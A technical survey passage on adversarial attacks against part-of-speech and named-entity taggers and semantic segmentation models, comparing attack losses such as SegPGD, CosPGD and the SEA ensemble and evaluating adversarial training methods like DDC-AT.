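An attack on a tagger has to make the predicted tags wrong while the correct tags stay known, because otherwise we can't tell whether a changed prediction is an error. Attacks on text classifiers usually do this by preserving meaning. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) explains that they limit some measure of distance between the original and altered texts so that both mean the same. For example, a positive film review is still positive after its wording changes if its meaning stays the same.

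Replacing one word can change another word's correct tag without changing the sentence's meaning much. In "They plan to return", "return" is a verb. If an attacker replaces "to" with "a", the sentence means almost the same, but "return" is now a noun. A tagger that changes its tag for "return" is correct, so the change should not count as a successful attack.

Yang, Wu and Zhao (2023), in *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference*, call this problem label shift and find it widespread in existing attacks. In one of their examples, an attack replaced "Sydney" with "soccer" in "the 2000 Sydney Paralympics" but kept the place label. Large shifts seem to be uncommon. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) compares tags before and after attacks on text classifiers, and finds that substitutions often preserve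 the sentence structure. In two outliers, however, replacing one word changed the tags of five words in one case and eight in the other. Those tags presumably came from an automatic tagger, so some of the changes may be tagging errors.

An attacker can also change a word's predicted tag by editing a different word, because a tagger's prediction for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. *SeqAttack* (Simoncini and Spanakis, 2021) gives an example in which changing "standings" to "ranking" made a named-entity recogniser stop labelling "Super G" as a name. The edit doesn't affect whether "Super G" is a name, so the new prediction is clearly an error.

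### An attack that rewrites the sentence

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, trained a network to rewrite whole sentences so that a tagger would mislabel them. A rewritten sentence has no human labels, so they used two other taggers as a substitute. If A is the tagger under attack, B and C are the reference taggers, and f measures how far two sets of tags agree, the attack score is

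$$s_p = f(B,C)-f(A,B)-f(A,C).$$

The score is highest when B and C agree with each other and A disagrees with both. (The paper calls f a measure of difference, but the signs make sense only if it measures agreement.) Two other terms reward fluency, measured with the language model GPT-2, and closeness in meaning to the original. Reinforcement learning adjusted the generator's parameters to make high-scoring sentences more likely.

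Tagger A was a BiLSTM with a CRF, similar to Yasunaga and colleagues' tagger, and B and C were the Stanford and Senna taggers. The method depends on B and C making different mistakes from A. Han and colleagues tested this on dependency parsers. When they replaced both reference parsers with retrained copies of the parser under attack, the share of words that human annotators judged to be wrongly linked fell from 18.3% to 11.4%.

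A simpler attack, run for comparison, takes one gradient step on the embeddings and replaces a word with the one nearest to the perturbed vector. The table gives the tagger's errors on Penn Treebank text. The middle columns use only sentences on which B and C agree.

| Sentences | Words wrong, by reference taggers | Sentences wrong, by reference taggers | Words wrong, by human check | Sentences wrong, by human check |
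|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.2% | 45.7% | not reported | not reported |
| One-step word replacement | 6.5% | 71.6% | 1.8% | 16% |
| Sentence generator | 14.5% | 89.0% | 8.1% | 52% |

The 89% overstates the attack's effect, since 45.7% of unaltered sentences contain errors by the same measure. The human check covered only 50 samples and is hard to interpret without a figure for unaltered text. After the simpler attack, the annotators found errors in 1.8% of words, which is below the tagger's ordinary error rate of about 2.5% on the treebank. They may have accepted tags that differ from the treebank's labels, or the sampled sentences may have been easier. The generator clearly causes more errors than word replacement, but it is unclear how much of the 52% is due to the attack.

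The attack also has no fixed perturbation set, so it can make large changes even though its reward favours similar sentences. In one example, the attack changed "Market crumbled" to "The market went", and the tagger labelled "The" as a proper noun. The label is wrong, but the error doesn't show how robust the tagger is to a small change in the original sentence.

Han and colleagues then added 1,000 generated sentences to the training data. Accuracy on the ordinary test set rose from 97.55% to 97.68%, but they do not report attacking the retrained tagger. Their result, like that of Yasunaga and colleagues, is therefore evidence of regularisation.

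The parser was retested after retraining. Adding 2,000 generated sentences to its training data raised its clean accuracy from 95.42% to 95.63%. Adding 2,000 ordinary newspaper sentences labelled by the reference parsers raised it to 95.51%, so additional text alone could account for about two-fifths of the gain. Under attack, retraining on the generated sentences reduced the share of words with errors from 18.3% to 17.0%, and the share of sentences with errors from 72% to 70%. The second difference is one sentence in a sample of 50, but the paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻²¹ for it, which no sound test could produce from so small a difference.

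### Attacks on names, context and spelling

Names make it easier to keep the correct labels, because an attacker can replace one name with another of the same type. In *RockNER*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) took replacements from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, they replaced "Beijing" with "Bari", since both are big cities. They kept only names that the recognisers under test mislabelled when given the name alone. They also replaced up to three context words per sentence with unusual but grammatical alternatives suggested by BERT.

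The best recogniser, based on RoBERTa, had an F1 of 92.4 on the original text. This fell to 87.2 with new context words, 63.4 with new names and 58.5 with both. Lin and colleagues conclude that recognisers memorise names more than they use context. They also tried three ways of adding altered sentences to the training data. The best method, replacing the letters of each name with random ones, raised the score with both changes to 60.0, recovering 1.5 of the 33.9 points lost. This is not adversarial training, because the added sentences were not chosen to fool the model.

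One attack in *Breaking BERT* (Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij, 2021) replaces the words around a name with synonyms and leaves the name unchanged. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones affect the prediction most, then tries synonyms for those words. On news text, it made BERT mislabel 36.3% of names completely and another 51.0% partly, usually with a single replacement. In one case, changing "bought" to "purchased" made BERT label only "China" in "Republic of China".

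Dirkson and colleagues required each synonym to have the same part-of-speech tag as the original word, but this filter still allowed changes such as "open" to "openness" and "influence" to "implication". The filter is even less reliable for attacking a tagger, because the attacker would need another tagger to check that the correct tags had not changed. *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition* (2023) also depends on automatic tags and parses.

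Spelling changes avoid much of this difficulty. A misspelt verb is usually still a verb, although swapping two letters can turn "form" into "from". Simoncini and Spanakis tested a BERT recogniser with DeepWordBug, an attack that swaps, replaces, inserts or deletes letters. With up to five such edits, the attack caused at least one error in 78% of sentences when it could alter names, and in 27% when it could not.

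Training for noisy text addresses a related problem. *NAT* (2020) describes two methods for models that label words. One adds misspelt copies of sentences to the training data, and the other trains the model to represent the clean and noisy versions alike. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021), in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, made the noise more realistic by training a network to imitate the errors of text-scanning software. Both papers report better results on noisy text, but scanning errors aren't designed to fool a model. A criminal might alter text deliberately to fool one, which is why *PiMRef* (2025), which describes a phishing email detector, includes tests of its entity recogniser against inserted words and altered letters.

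### From embedding balls to real words

Adversarial training on embeddings makes a tagger stable only within a small, fixed distance of the original embedding. As in the earlier 20-word example, even a close synonym is likely to lie well beyond that distance, where the training gives no assurance of stability. Increasing the distance enough to include synonyms would also include words with different meanings and tags.

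A defender can instead train on text with real substitutions. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) calls this explicit augmentation, in contrast to implicit changes to embeddings. The examples are realistic, but it is hard to find the one that most increases the model's loss. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five permitted alternatives, the sentence has 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, versions. The program can't test them all, and because words are discrete, it can't follow a gradient from one word to its replacement.

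Training on the convex hull of a word's synonyms makes gradients usable again. If v₀ is the word's embedding and v₁ to v_k are those of its permitted synonyms, the hull is the set of all their weighted averages:

$$\Big\{\sum_{j=0}^{k}\lambda_j v_j \;:\; \lambda_j\ge 0,\ \sum_{j=0}^{k}\lambda_j=1\Big\}$$

The attack adjusts the weights λ by gradient steps to find the most damaging mixture for each word. Every permitted synonym is a point in the hull, however far it lies from the original word. For example, if a word is at (0, 0) in two dimensions and its synonyms are at (4, 0) and (0, 3), the hull is a triangle with an area of 6. A disc centred on the word would need an area of about 50 to include both synonyms.

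Most points in the hull are still not words, and the protection depends on the list of synonyms. For a tagger, the list would have to change with the context, because "influence" can be a noun or a verb and a replacement that suits one may not suit the other. Most work on training with substitutions deals with classifying whole texts, so its results are only indirect evidence about taggers. The same is true of Altinisik and colleagues' finding that embedding-trained BERT classifiers were the least robust to real word changes.

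Yang and colleagues provide closer evidence, because they attacked an entity recogniser trained with FreeLB, the multi-step embedding method. Their attack inserts the first or last word of a name elsewhere in the sentence. For example, adding "Fischer" at the beginning stopped a model from recognising "Paul Fischer" as a person. To avoid label shift, they ignore label changes within two words of the insertion. FreeLB training gave almost no protection. It lowered the attack's success rate from 73.2% to 70.5% on English and raised it from 85.5% to 86.0% on Chinese.

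These success rates overstate the number of wrong labels because the attack also succeeds if the model's label for the inserted word changes when the original name is hidden. This change reveals an inconsistency, but each label might be correct for its own sentence. For the English BERT model, 55.4% of names triggered this second kind of success and only 22.3% triggered the first.

### Attacking the retrained models

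Several research teams retrained entity recognisers on attacked text, then repeated the attack. They made the training examples once, against the original model, whereas adversarial training of image classifiers makes new ones at every step. The table gives the share of sentences on which each attack succeeded. BERT-Attack replaces words with alternatives that BERT suggests, and here it could not alter names.

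| Training examples | Attack | Success before | Success after | Clean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 with changed letters | DeepWordBug | 89% | 82% | 90 → 90 |
| 1,000 with changed words | BERT-Attack | 20% | 12% | 90 → 91 |
| Inserted words, English | Yang and colleagues | 73.2% | 68.6% | 89.2 → 75.4 |
| Inserted words, Chinese | Yang and colleagues | 85.5% | 77.7% | 85.0 → 84.1 |

The first two rows come from Simoncini and Spanakis, who describe the protection as significant. That seems fair for changed words, but the letter attack still succeeds against the retrained model on four sentences out of five. F1 under the letter attack improved more, from 51 to 79. But in the sentences where the attack succeeded, the retrained model mislabelled 67% of the names on average, compared with 78% before retraining. The rise in F1 is hard to explain unless the attack failed mainly on sentences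 with many names.

Yang and colleagues say their retraining did not substantially damage F1, which is true for Chinese but not for English. On English, randomly hiding the first and last words of names during training, with a probability of 0.3, worked better. It lowered the attack's success rate to 63.7% and F1 only to 88.8, but on Chinese it made the model slightly easier to attack.

In *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues used gradients to find the most influential words and replaced up to three of them. Adversarial training raised F1 under this attack by about 8% on one news dataset and 18% on a larger, more varied one.

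None of these tests was fully adaptive. Simoncini and Spanakis searched for new edits against each retrained model, which is better than reusing old examples, but they didn't redesign the attack to exploit the defence. They also limited it to 512 queries and 45 or 60 seconds per sentence, and tested each retrained model only against the attack that had produced its training examples. A stronger test would give the attack more time, combine changes to letters and words, and count a sentence as safe only if every attack failed. An adaptive attacker of Han and colleagues' tagger would train a new sentence generator against the retrained model. No one seems to have published an adaptive attack on an adversarially trained part-of-speech tagger.

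There is also research on mathematical guarantees against word substitution, including *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026). A guarantee for a tagger would have to cover every tag in the sentence, and its usefulness would be limited by the quality of the list of substitutions assumed to leave those tags unchanged.

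## Why attacking a segmentation model needs a different loss

A semantic segmentation model, like a tagger, makes many predictions from one input, assigning a class to every pixel. For an image of 473 by 473 pixels, that is 223,729 predictions. The attacker can follow gradients, as with image classifiers, but wants one small change to the image to make as many of these predictions wrong as possible.

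Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that a model labels correctly, can be high even for a poor model when one class covers most of the data. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, calculate that background makes up 74% of the pixels in the validation images of Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of object. A model that labelled every pixel as background would have 74% pixel accuracy without recognising any objects.

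Mean intersection over union (mIoU) gives every class equal weight. For a class s,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s=\frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s},$$

where TP is the number of pixels of that class labelled correctly, FP the number of other pixels wrongly given that label, and FN the number of pixels of that class given some other label. The mIoU is the average over all K classes. The all-background model would score 74% on background and zero on the 20 objects, an mIoU of 3.5%.

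The most effective attack depends on which of the two measures is used. Suppose a test set has 900 road pixels and 100 person pixels, all labelled correctly, and an attack changes 50 of the labels.

| Change | Pixel accuracy | Road IoU | Person IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 person pixels become road | 95% | 94.7% | 50.0% | 72.4% |
| 50 road pixels become person | 95% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 80.6% |

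### How wrong pixels take over the gradient

The obvious attack adds up the cross-entropy losses of all the pixels and runs PGD on the total. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, explain why this is inefficient. An image classifier makes one prediction, so a higher loss brings the attack closer to its goal. In segmentation, the total can rise a lot without any new errors. If the model gives a pixel's correct class a probability of 0.05, the pixel is already wrong and its loss is about 3.0. Lowering that probability to 0.0001 adds 6.2 to the total without creating an error. With two classes, lowering the correct class's probability from 0.9 to 0.49 makes a correct pixel wrong but adds only 0.6.

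PGD prefers the useless change because of how the cross-entropy gradient behaves, as Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) show in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. If u_k is a pixel's score for class k, p_k the resulting probability and y the correct class, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k}=p_k-\mathbb 1[k=y],\qquad \frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2\;\le\;\|\nabla_u L\|_2^2\;\le\;(1-p_y)^2+(1-p_y).$$

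Both bounds grow as p_y falls, so the most badly misclassified pixels have the largest gradients. With two classes, the gradient's length is exactly √2(1−p_y). This is 0.95√2 for the misclassified pixel with p_y = 0.05 and 0.1√2 for a correctly classified pixel with p_y = 0.9, so the misclassified pixel's gradient is 9.5 times as large.

Suppose that brightening one point in the picture would raise the correct pixel's loss and lower the wrong pixel's, and that both pixels' scores are equally sensitive to that point. PGD uses only the sign of the total gradient, so it darkens the point. It would take ten such correct pixels to outweigh the wrong one. (In a real network, sensitivity to the image also varies between pixels, so 9.5 is only part of the calculation.)

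The attack eventually targets the pixels the model still classifies correctly, but it needs many steps. Gu and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Its mIoU was 28.79% after ten PGD steps, 17.3% after 20, 9.29% after 40 and 3.95% after 100. Mądry and colleagues' image classifier lost only about four points between seven and 20 steps. A ten-step test therefore gives a rough idea of a classifier's robustness but can badly overstate a segmentation model's.

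### Changing the weight of each pixel

Gu and colleagues' attack, SegPGD, splits the pixels at each step into the correct ones, C, and the wrong ones, W, and weights their losses differently:

$$L_t=\frac{1-\lambda_t}{HW}\sum_{i\in C}L_i+\frac{\lambda_t}{HW}\sum_{i\in W}L_i,\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

H and W in the denominators are the image's height and width, t is the current step, and T is the total number of steps. At the first step, λ is zero and only correctly classified pixels contribute to the loss. Halfway through, a misclassified pixel has a third of the weight of a correctly classified one, and by the end the weights are nearly equal.

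An older attack called dense adversary generation (DAG) ignores misclassified pixels throughout, so nothing in its loss stops later changes to the image from returning those pixels to their correct labels. Gu and colleagues found that fixed weights also did worse than a rising one, while two curved schedules did about as well as the linear one. SegPGD reached a lower mIoU than PGD in the same number of steps on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

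SegPGD treats all wrong pixels alike, whether they are barely wrong or hopelessly wrong. *CosPGD* (2023) proposes a smooth weight instead, the cosine similarity between a pixel's predicted probabilities p and its correct label, written as a one-hot vector:

$$L=\frac{p_y}{\|p\|_2}\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}.$$

The weight is close to 1 for a confidently correct pixel and close to 0 for a confidently wrong one.

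Croce and colleagues replace cross-entropy altogether in one of their attacks. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities p are from the one-hot label e_y by comparing each with their average m:

$$L_{\mathrm{JS}}=\tfrac12\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e_y\,\|\,m)\big),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+e_y).$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but this loss never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, so no single pixel can contribute much. Its gradient is

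$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{JS}}}{\partial u_k}=\tfrac12\,p_y\ln\!\Big(\frac{p_y}{1+p_y}\Big)\big(\mathbb 1[k=y]-p_k\big),$$

which vanishes as p_y approaches zero. In an attack on an image classifier this would be a serious defect, because confident predictions can leave the attack without a gradient. In segmentation it lets the attack leave hopeless pixels alone. With two classes, the gradient is largest at a p_y of about 0.32, so the attack works hardest on pixels that have only just become wrong and might easily change back.

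Masked cross-entropy, another of Croce and colleagues' losses, simply leaves the wrong pixels out:

$$L_{\mathrm{MCE}}=\mathbb 1\big[\arg\max_k u_k=y\big]\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}.$$

Masking out pixels that are already fooled has the same weakness as DAG, because pixels can flip back and forth between correct and incorrect. The mask also conflicts with how APGD adjusts its step size, which depends on whether the loss is rising. Fooling a pixel removes its loss from the masked total, so the total can fall even as the attack succeeds. Croce and colleagues, who use APGD, therefore apply the mask only when computing the gradient.

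The table shows the size of a wrong pixel's gradient for two classes, as a multiple of the gradient of a correct pixel at 0.9. The CosPGD calculation holds the weight fixed while taking the gradient.

| Loss | Wrong pixel at 0.05 | Wrong pixel at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed cross-entropy | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| CosPGD | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2.2 | 0.1 |
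| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0 |

Croce and colleagues conjecture that masking works best when the perturbation limit is large, because misclassified pixels then lie far from the decision boundary and rarely become correct again. With a small limit, they suggest, many pixels stay near the boundary and the attack must keep accounting for pixels on both sides, which favours the Jensen–Shannon loss. Their results on adversarially trained models mostly fit this explanation, although they did not test it directly.

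### A loss aimed at mIoU

An attacker who wants to lower mIoU has a further problem. Researchers usually add up TP, FP and FN over the whole test set before dividing, so the effect of changing one image depends on the predictions for all the others. Croce and colleagues get round this with an upper bound. Leaving FP out of the denominator can only make the fraction larger, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s\le\frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FN_s}=\frac{TP_s}{N_s},$$

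where N_s is the number of pixels of class s. The right-hand side is the model's accuracy on that class. Averaging over the classes and splitting the count by image i gives

$$\mathrm{mIoU}\le\frac1K\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{TP_s}{N_s}=\frac1K\sum_i\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{TP_{s,i}}{N_s}.$$

The last expression is a sum over images, so the attacker can reduce it one image at a time. A correct pixel counts for 1/N_s, which makes pixels of rare classes more valuable. The class-balanced version of masked cross-entropy uses this weight:

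$$L_{\mathrm{MCE\text{-}Bal}}=\frac{1}{N_y}\,\mathbb 1\big[\arg\max_k u_k=y\big]\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}.$$

Croce and colleagues take the counts N from the training set, so the attack needs no information about the test set.

In the road example, a person pixel counts nine times as much as a road pixel. The bound is 75% when 50 person pixels become road, close to the true mIoU of 72.4%. It is 97.2% when 50 road pixels become person, but the true mIoU is 80.6%. The bound misses most of this second drop in mIoU because it ignores false positives, so an attack based on it will give too little weight to changes that fill an image with a rare class.

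### Radius reduction and the SEA ensemble

Even with a better loss, the search sometimes got stuck. Croce and colleagues noticed that raising the perturbation limit eventually brought accuracy down to zero, and concluded that the gradients were usable and the search was at fault. They therefore start with too large a limit and tighten it. Of 300 steps, the attack spends 90 within 2ε, 90 within 1.5ε and 120 within the real limit ε. Each time the limit shrinks, the attack projects the current image into the smaller set and continues from there. On an adversarially trained Pascal VOC model, this did better in almost every case than either 300 steps at a fixed limit or three restarts of 100 steps, with the largest gains at ε = 12/255.

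The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs this procedure once with each of three losses: Jensen–Shannon, masked cross-entropy and the class-balanced version. Like AutoAttack, it takes the worst result for each image. This is easy for pixel accuracy, which can be measured separately for each image, but for mIoU the best choice for one image depends on the choices for the rest. An attack that makes the model miss the only bicycle in an image may lower mIoU a lot or very little, depending on how many bicycle pixels remain correct in other images. With three attacks and the 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC, there are about 10⁶⁹¹ combinations.

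SEA therefore uses a greedy search:

1. Choose the single attack with the lowest mIoU over the whole test set, and use its result for every image.
2. Put the images in random order.
3. For each image, check whether switching to another attack's result would lower the overall mIoU, and switch if it would.
4. Repeat from step 2 until a full round brings no improvement.

The search usually takes five to ten rounds, and it needs very little computation because the program has already stored the counts for every image and attack. It stops at a local optimum, so a better combination may exist and the reported mIoU is still an upper bound.

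### The attacks compared on one model

Croce and colleagues compared the attacks on a Pascal VOC model that they had adversarially trained with a limit of 4/255. Without an attack, the model had 92.7% pixel accuracy and 75.9% mIoU. Each individual attack ran for 300 steps.

| Attack | Pixel accuracy, 8/255 | mIoU, 8/255 | Pixel accuracy, 12/255 | mIoU, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 77.8% | 47.3% | 56.6% | 26.4% |
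| SegPGD | 74.2% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 15.8% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 73.9% | 41.3% | 38.6% | 15.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 74.0% | 40.6% | 31.5% | 10.3% |
| Class-balanced masked | 77.4% | 38.4% | 36.9% | 6.7% |
| SEA | 71.7% | 34.6% | 28.1% | 5.5% |

At 12/255, pixel accuracy is twice as high under CosPGD as under SEA. At 4/255, the choice of attack makes little difference to pixel accuracy, which is 88.7% under SegPGD and 88.6% under SEA. mIoU at that limit is slightly lower under SegPGD than under SEA, at 64.8% against 64.9%. The class-balanced attack gives the lowest mIoU of any single attack at the two larger limits, but it is the weakest attack at 4/255, where it leaves mIoU at 67.4%.

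Most of SEA's advantage over SegPGD at 12/255 comes from just one of its three attacks. Masked cross-entropy alone, with the same number of steps as SegPGD, accounts for 13.8 of the 17.2 points. But this comparison changes the search method as well as the loss. Croce and colleagues ran their own attacks using APGD with radius reduction, while SegPGD and CosPGD used ordinary PGD with a fixed limit. For the two older attacks, they also kept the step with the highest loss, which is not necessarily the one with the most wrong pixels. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the better search, but the table doesn't show how much.

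The result for CosPGD is the most doubtful. *CosPGD* reports that its attack is stronger than SegPGD, which contradicts this ranking. Croce and colleagues had no published code for either attack, so they wrote their own after corresponding with CosPGD's designers. They describe CosPGD's weight as using a sigmoid, which maps each class score separately to a value between 0 and 1, whereas the original attack uses a softmax, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

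The difference could be large. With 21 classes, one scoring 5 and the rest 0, the softmax weight is almost 1 if the high-scoring class is correct and about 0.007, roughly 150 times smaller, if another class is correct. The sigmoid weights are 0.41 and 0.20, and this twofold difference is too small to offset the misclassified pixel's much larger gradient. If the code matches the description, this may explain part of the poor result.

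The ranking is still in dispute. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a set of reliability benchmarks, calls CosPGD the state-of-the-art attack for tasks that make a prediction for each pixel. Besides segmentation, these tasks include estimating motion between video frames, where SegPGD's division into correct and wrong pixels has no obvious equivalent. For segmentation, a defender has good reason to run both CosPGD's original code and SEA.

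### Attacks on features and minimum perturbations

Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, kept the ordinary cross-entropy loss but added attacks on the inside of the network. A segmentation network usually has a backbone, which turns the picture into features, and a head, which turns the features into labels. Their cosine internal representation attack (CIRA) ignores the labels and pushes the backbone's features f_b towards a random vector z. A hybrid version, CIRA+, adds the usual loss:

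$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\tfrac12 L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\tfrac12\cos\big(f_b(x+\delta),z\big).$$

They justify the random target by saying that a random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any other vector. This is true if the entries are positive and negative equally often, but they draw the entries of z from between 0 and 1, and two such random vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The attack may instead work by evening out the features, since z has a similar value everywhere.

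The table gives the mIoU of two Cityscapes models with a perturbation limit of 0.03, about 8/255. Halmosi and Jelasity trained the first model only on adversarial images. The second, DDC-AT, is a 2021 model that other researchers trained on a mix of clean and adversarial images.

| Attack | DDC-AT | Trained only on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.70% | 42.47% |
| PGD, 6 steps | 28.70% | 19.01% |
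| PGD, 120 steps | 14.28% | 11.32% |
| CIRA, 120 steps | 10.89% | 35.09% |
| CIRA+, 120 steps | 0.53% | 13.79% |

Under PGD alone, DDC-AT appears the more robust of the two models. Under CIRA+, it has almost no robustness, and Halmosi and Jelasity attribute its PGD score to gradient masking. On the other model, plain PGD is stronger than either internal attack, so CIRA+ is useful alongside PGD but can't replace it.

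SEA also shows that DDC-AT is not robust, without attacking the features. On the Pascal VOC version, with perturbations limited to only 2/255, Croce and colleagues measured an mIoU of 3.9% under CosPGD, 2.2% under SegPGD and 0.1% under SEA.

Halmosi and Jelasity also used attacks that fix the damage and look for the smallest change that causes it:

$$\min_\delta\|\delta\|_\infty\quad\text{subject to at least 99\% of pixels being wrong.}$$

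One of these, ALMAProx, made a network with only ordinary training misclassify 99.18% of the pixels in a street scene by changing no value by more than 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. That change is about a quarter of one brightness level in a standard 256-level format, so saving the picture in that format would normally round it away.

ALMAProx is much weaker against robust models. Croce and colleagues tested it against their adversarially trained model on 160 Pascal VOC images. At a limit of 32/255, there were 77% of images where it failed to make the model misclassify 99% of the pixels. APGD with masked cross-entropy succeeded on every image and used fewer steps.

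In the 2024 study, Halmosi and colleagues combined ten attacks and took the most damaging result for each image. Four came from an earlier version of SEA that lacked the class-balanced loss. Another four were ALMAProx, the similar attack PDPGD, and DAG with two step sizes. For those four, they cut back any change that exceeded the limit. The remaining two, PAdam-CE and PAdam-Cos, replace PGD's signed steps with Adam, an optimiser common in ordinary training. PAdam-CE maximises plain cross-entropy, and PAdam-Cos minimises the cosine similarity between the class scores and the correct labels.

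They also calculate mIoU for each image and then take the mean. Suppose one picture has a bird covering 10,000 pixels and another has a bird covering 100, and an attack makes the model miss only the small one. The usual IoU for birds, which pools the pixels from both pictures, is still 99%, but the mean of the two per-image IoUs is 50%. These are some of their per-image results for Cityscapes, where the two robust models trained only on adversarial images.

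| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained against PGD | Trained against SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.18% | 33.37% | 32.68% |
| PAdam-CE | 1.39% | 20.66% | 23.11% |
| PAdam-Cos | 0.00% | 22.58% | 25.40% |
| Jensen–Shannon, the best of the SEA attacks | 0.67% | 17.15% | 25.14% |
| ALMAProx | 1.87% | 30.86% | 30.53% |
| All ten | 0.00% | 15.86% | 21.82% |

On the model trained against SegPGD, plain cross-entropy did better than every SEA loss, even though it had 200 steps and they had 300. The case against cross-entropy is therefore weaker than the gradient calculation suggests. Cross-entropy wastes effort, but a good optimiser can compensate, and a model trained against an attack that reweights pixels may be more robust to other attacks of that kind. On the model trained against PGD, the Jensen–Shannon loss was clearly stronger than cross-entropy.

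For Croce and colleagues' own models, the larger collection of attacks mostly confirms SEA's figures. The bigger of the two models tested had 70.57% pixel accuracy under all ten attacks at 8/255 and 71.0% under SEA, although the two teams resized the images differently. The way mIoU is averaged makes a far larger difference. The smaller model's mIoU under attack was 32.79% calculated the usual way and 13.20% averaged over images, because the attacks often removed small objects and left large ones.

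### The missing black-box attack

SEA has no equivalent of Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues say that designing an efficient black-box attack for segmentation is a research problem in itself, and warn that SEA could overestimate the robustness of a defence that relies on gradient masking. Halmosi and colleagues' ten attacks all use gradients too.

As a partial check for masking, Croce and colleagues made adversarial images on one model and tried them on another. The target was an adversarially trained model for ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, and its pixel accuracy on unaltered images is 69.1%. At 8/255, images made on an ordinary model left its accuracy at 68.6%, and images made on a less robust adversarially trained model left it at 63.1%. SEA, with full access to the target, reduced it to 33.3%. Both transfer attacks were weaker than SEA, so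 there is no sign of masking. But transfer is a weak test, because the images are made without any feedback from the target model.

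## Training segmentation models that withstand attack

Researchers train most robust segmentation models with the same loop that Mądry and colleagues used for image classifiers. They have varied the mix of images in each batch, the attack that alters them and the network's initial parameters. Several of the resulting models seemed robust at first but not under longer attacks.

### DDC-AT and its extra branches

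Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020), in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, began by training a network on batches in which half the images were clean and half had been altered by a three-step attack with a perturbation limit of about 8/255. They kept the clean half because training on attacked images made the network worse on clean ones.

The main method, DDC-AT, adds two temporary branches to the network during training, an auxiliary branch and a mask branch. It compares the model's label for each clean pixel with its label for the same pixel after the attack. If the labels agree, the main branch trains on the clean pixel. If they differ, the pixel probably lies near a decision boundary, and the auxiliary branch trains on it instead. The main branch also trains on all the pixels of attacked images. The mask branch learns to predict which of the other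 two branches each clean pixel should go to.

The idea is that a clean pixel near the boundary and its attacked version look too different for one branch to learn both at once. As training continues, fewer labels change under the attack and the pixels move to the main branch, until almost none remain in the auxiliary branch. The finished model keeps only the main branch, so it needs no more computation than an ordinary model.

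Xu and colleagues tested the method on Pascal VOC with PSPNet, a widely used segmentation network. The scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU), and those for the robust models are averages over two training runs.

| Training | Clean | 2-step attack | 4-step attack | 6-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 18.9% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Half-clean batches | 74.3% | 68.1% | 44.5% | 27.9% |
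| DDC-AT | 76.0% | 75.6% | 47.9% | 33.8% |

DDC-AT seemed to recover most of the lost clean mIoU and add robustness, but the scores were still falling at six attack steps. Xu and colleagues wrote that ten or 20 steps would change them by no more than 2.5 points. When Gu and colleagues attacked the released PSPNet model, however, its mIoU kept falling, from 28.46% after ten PGD steps to 19.03% after 20 and 10.51% after 100.

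The original results also showed a sign of gradient masking, because a black-box attack did more damage than a white-box one. Xu and colleagues made adversarial images on other adversarially trained networks and transferred them to DDC-AT. With two steps, this black-box attack left an mIoU of 61.5%, while the white-box attack with the same settings left 75.6%. The anomaly was easy to overlook because the white-box attack was stronger with four or six steps.

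When Croce and colleagues ran SEA on DDC-AT, the model's pixel accuracy fell to 0.2% at a limit of 2/255 and to 0.0% at 8/255, the limit used in training. The simpler model trained on half-clean batches did no better, with 0.0% at 4/255.

### SegPGD-AT and the share of clean images

Gu and colleagues kept the half-clean batches but replaced the training attack with SegPGD, which gives more weight to pixels the model still labels correctly. A training attack can run for only a few steps, so they expected a more efficient attack to produce harder examples with the same computation. These are their results for PSPNet, again in mIoU.

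| Training attack | VOC, clean | VOC, 100-step PGD | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 3 steps | 74.51% | 13.89% | 71.28% | 3.95% |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 75.38% | 14.49% | 71.01% | 13.04% |
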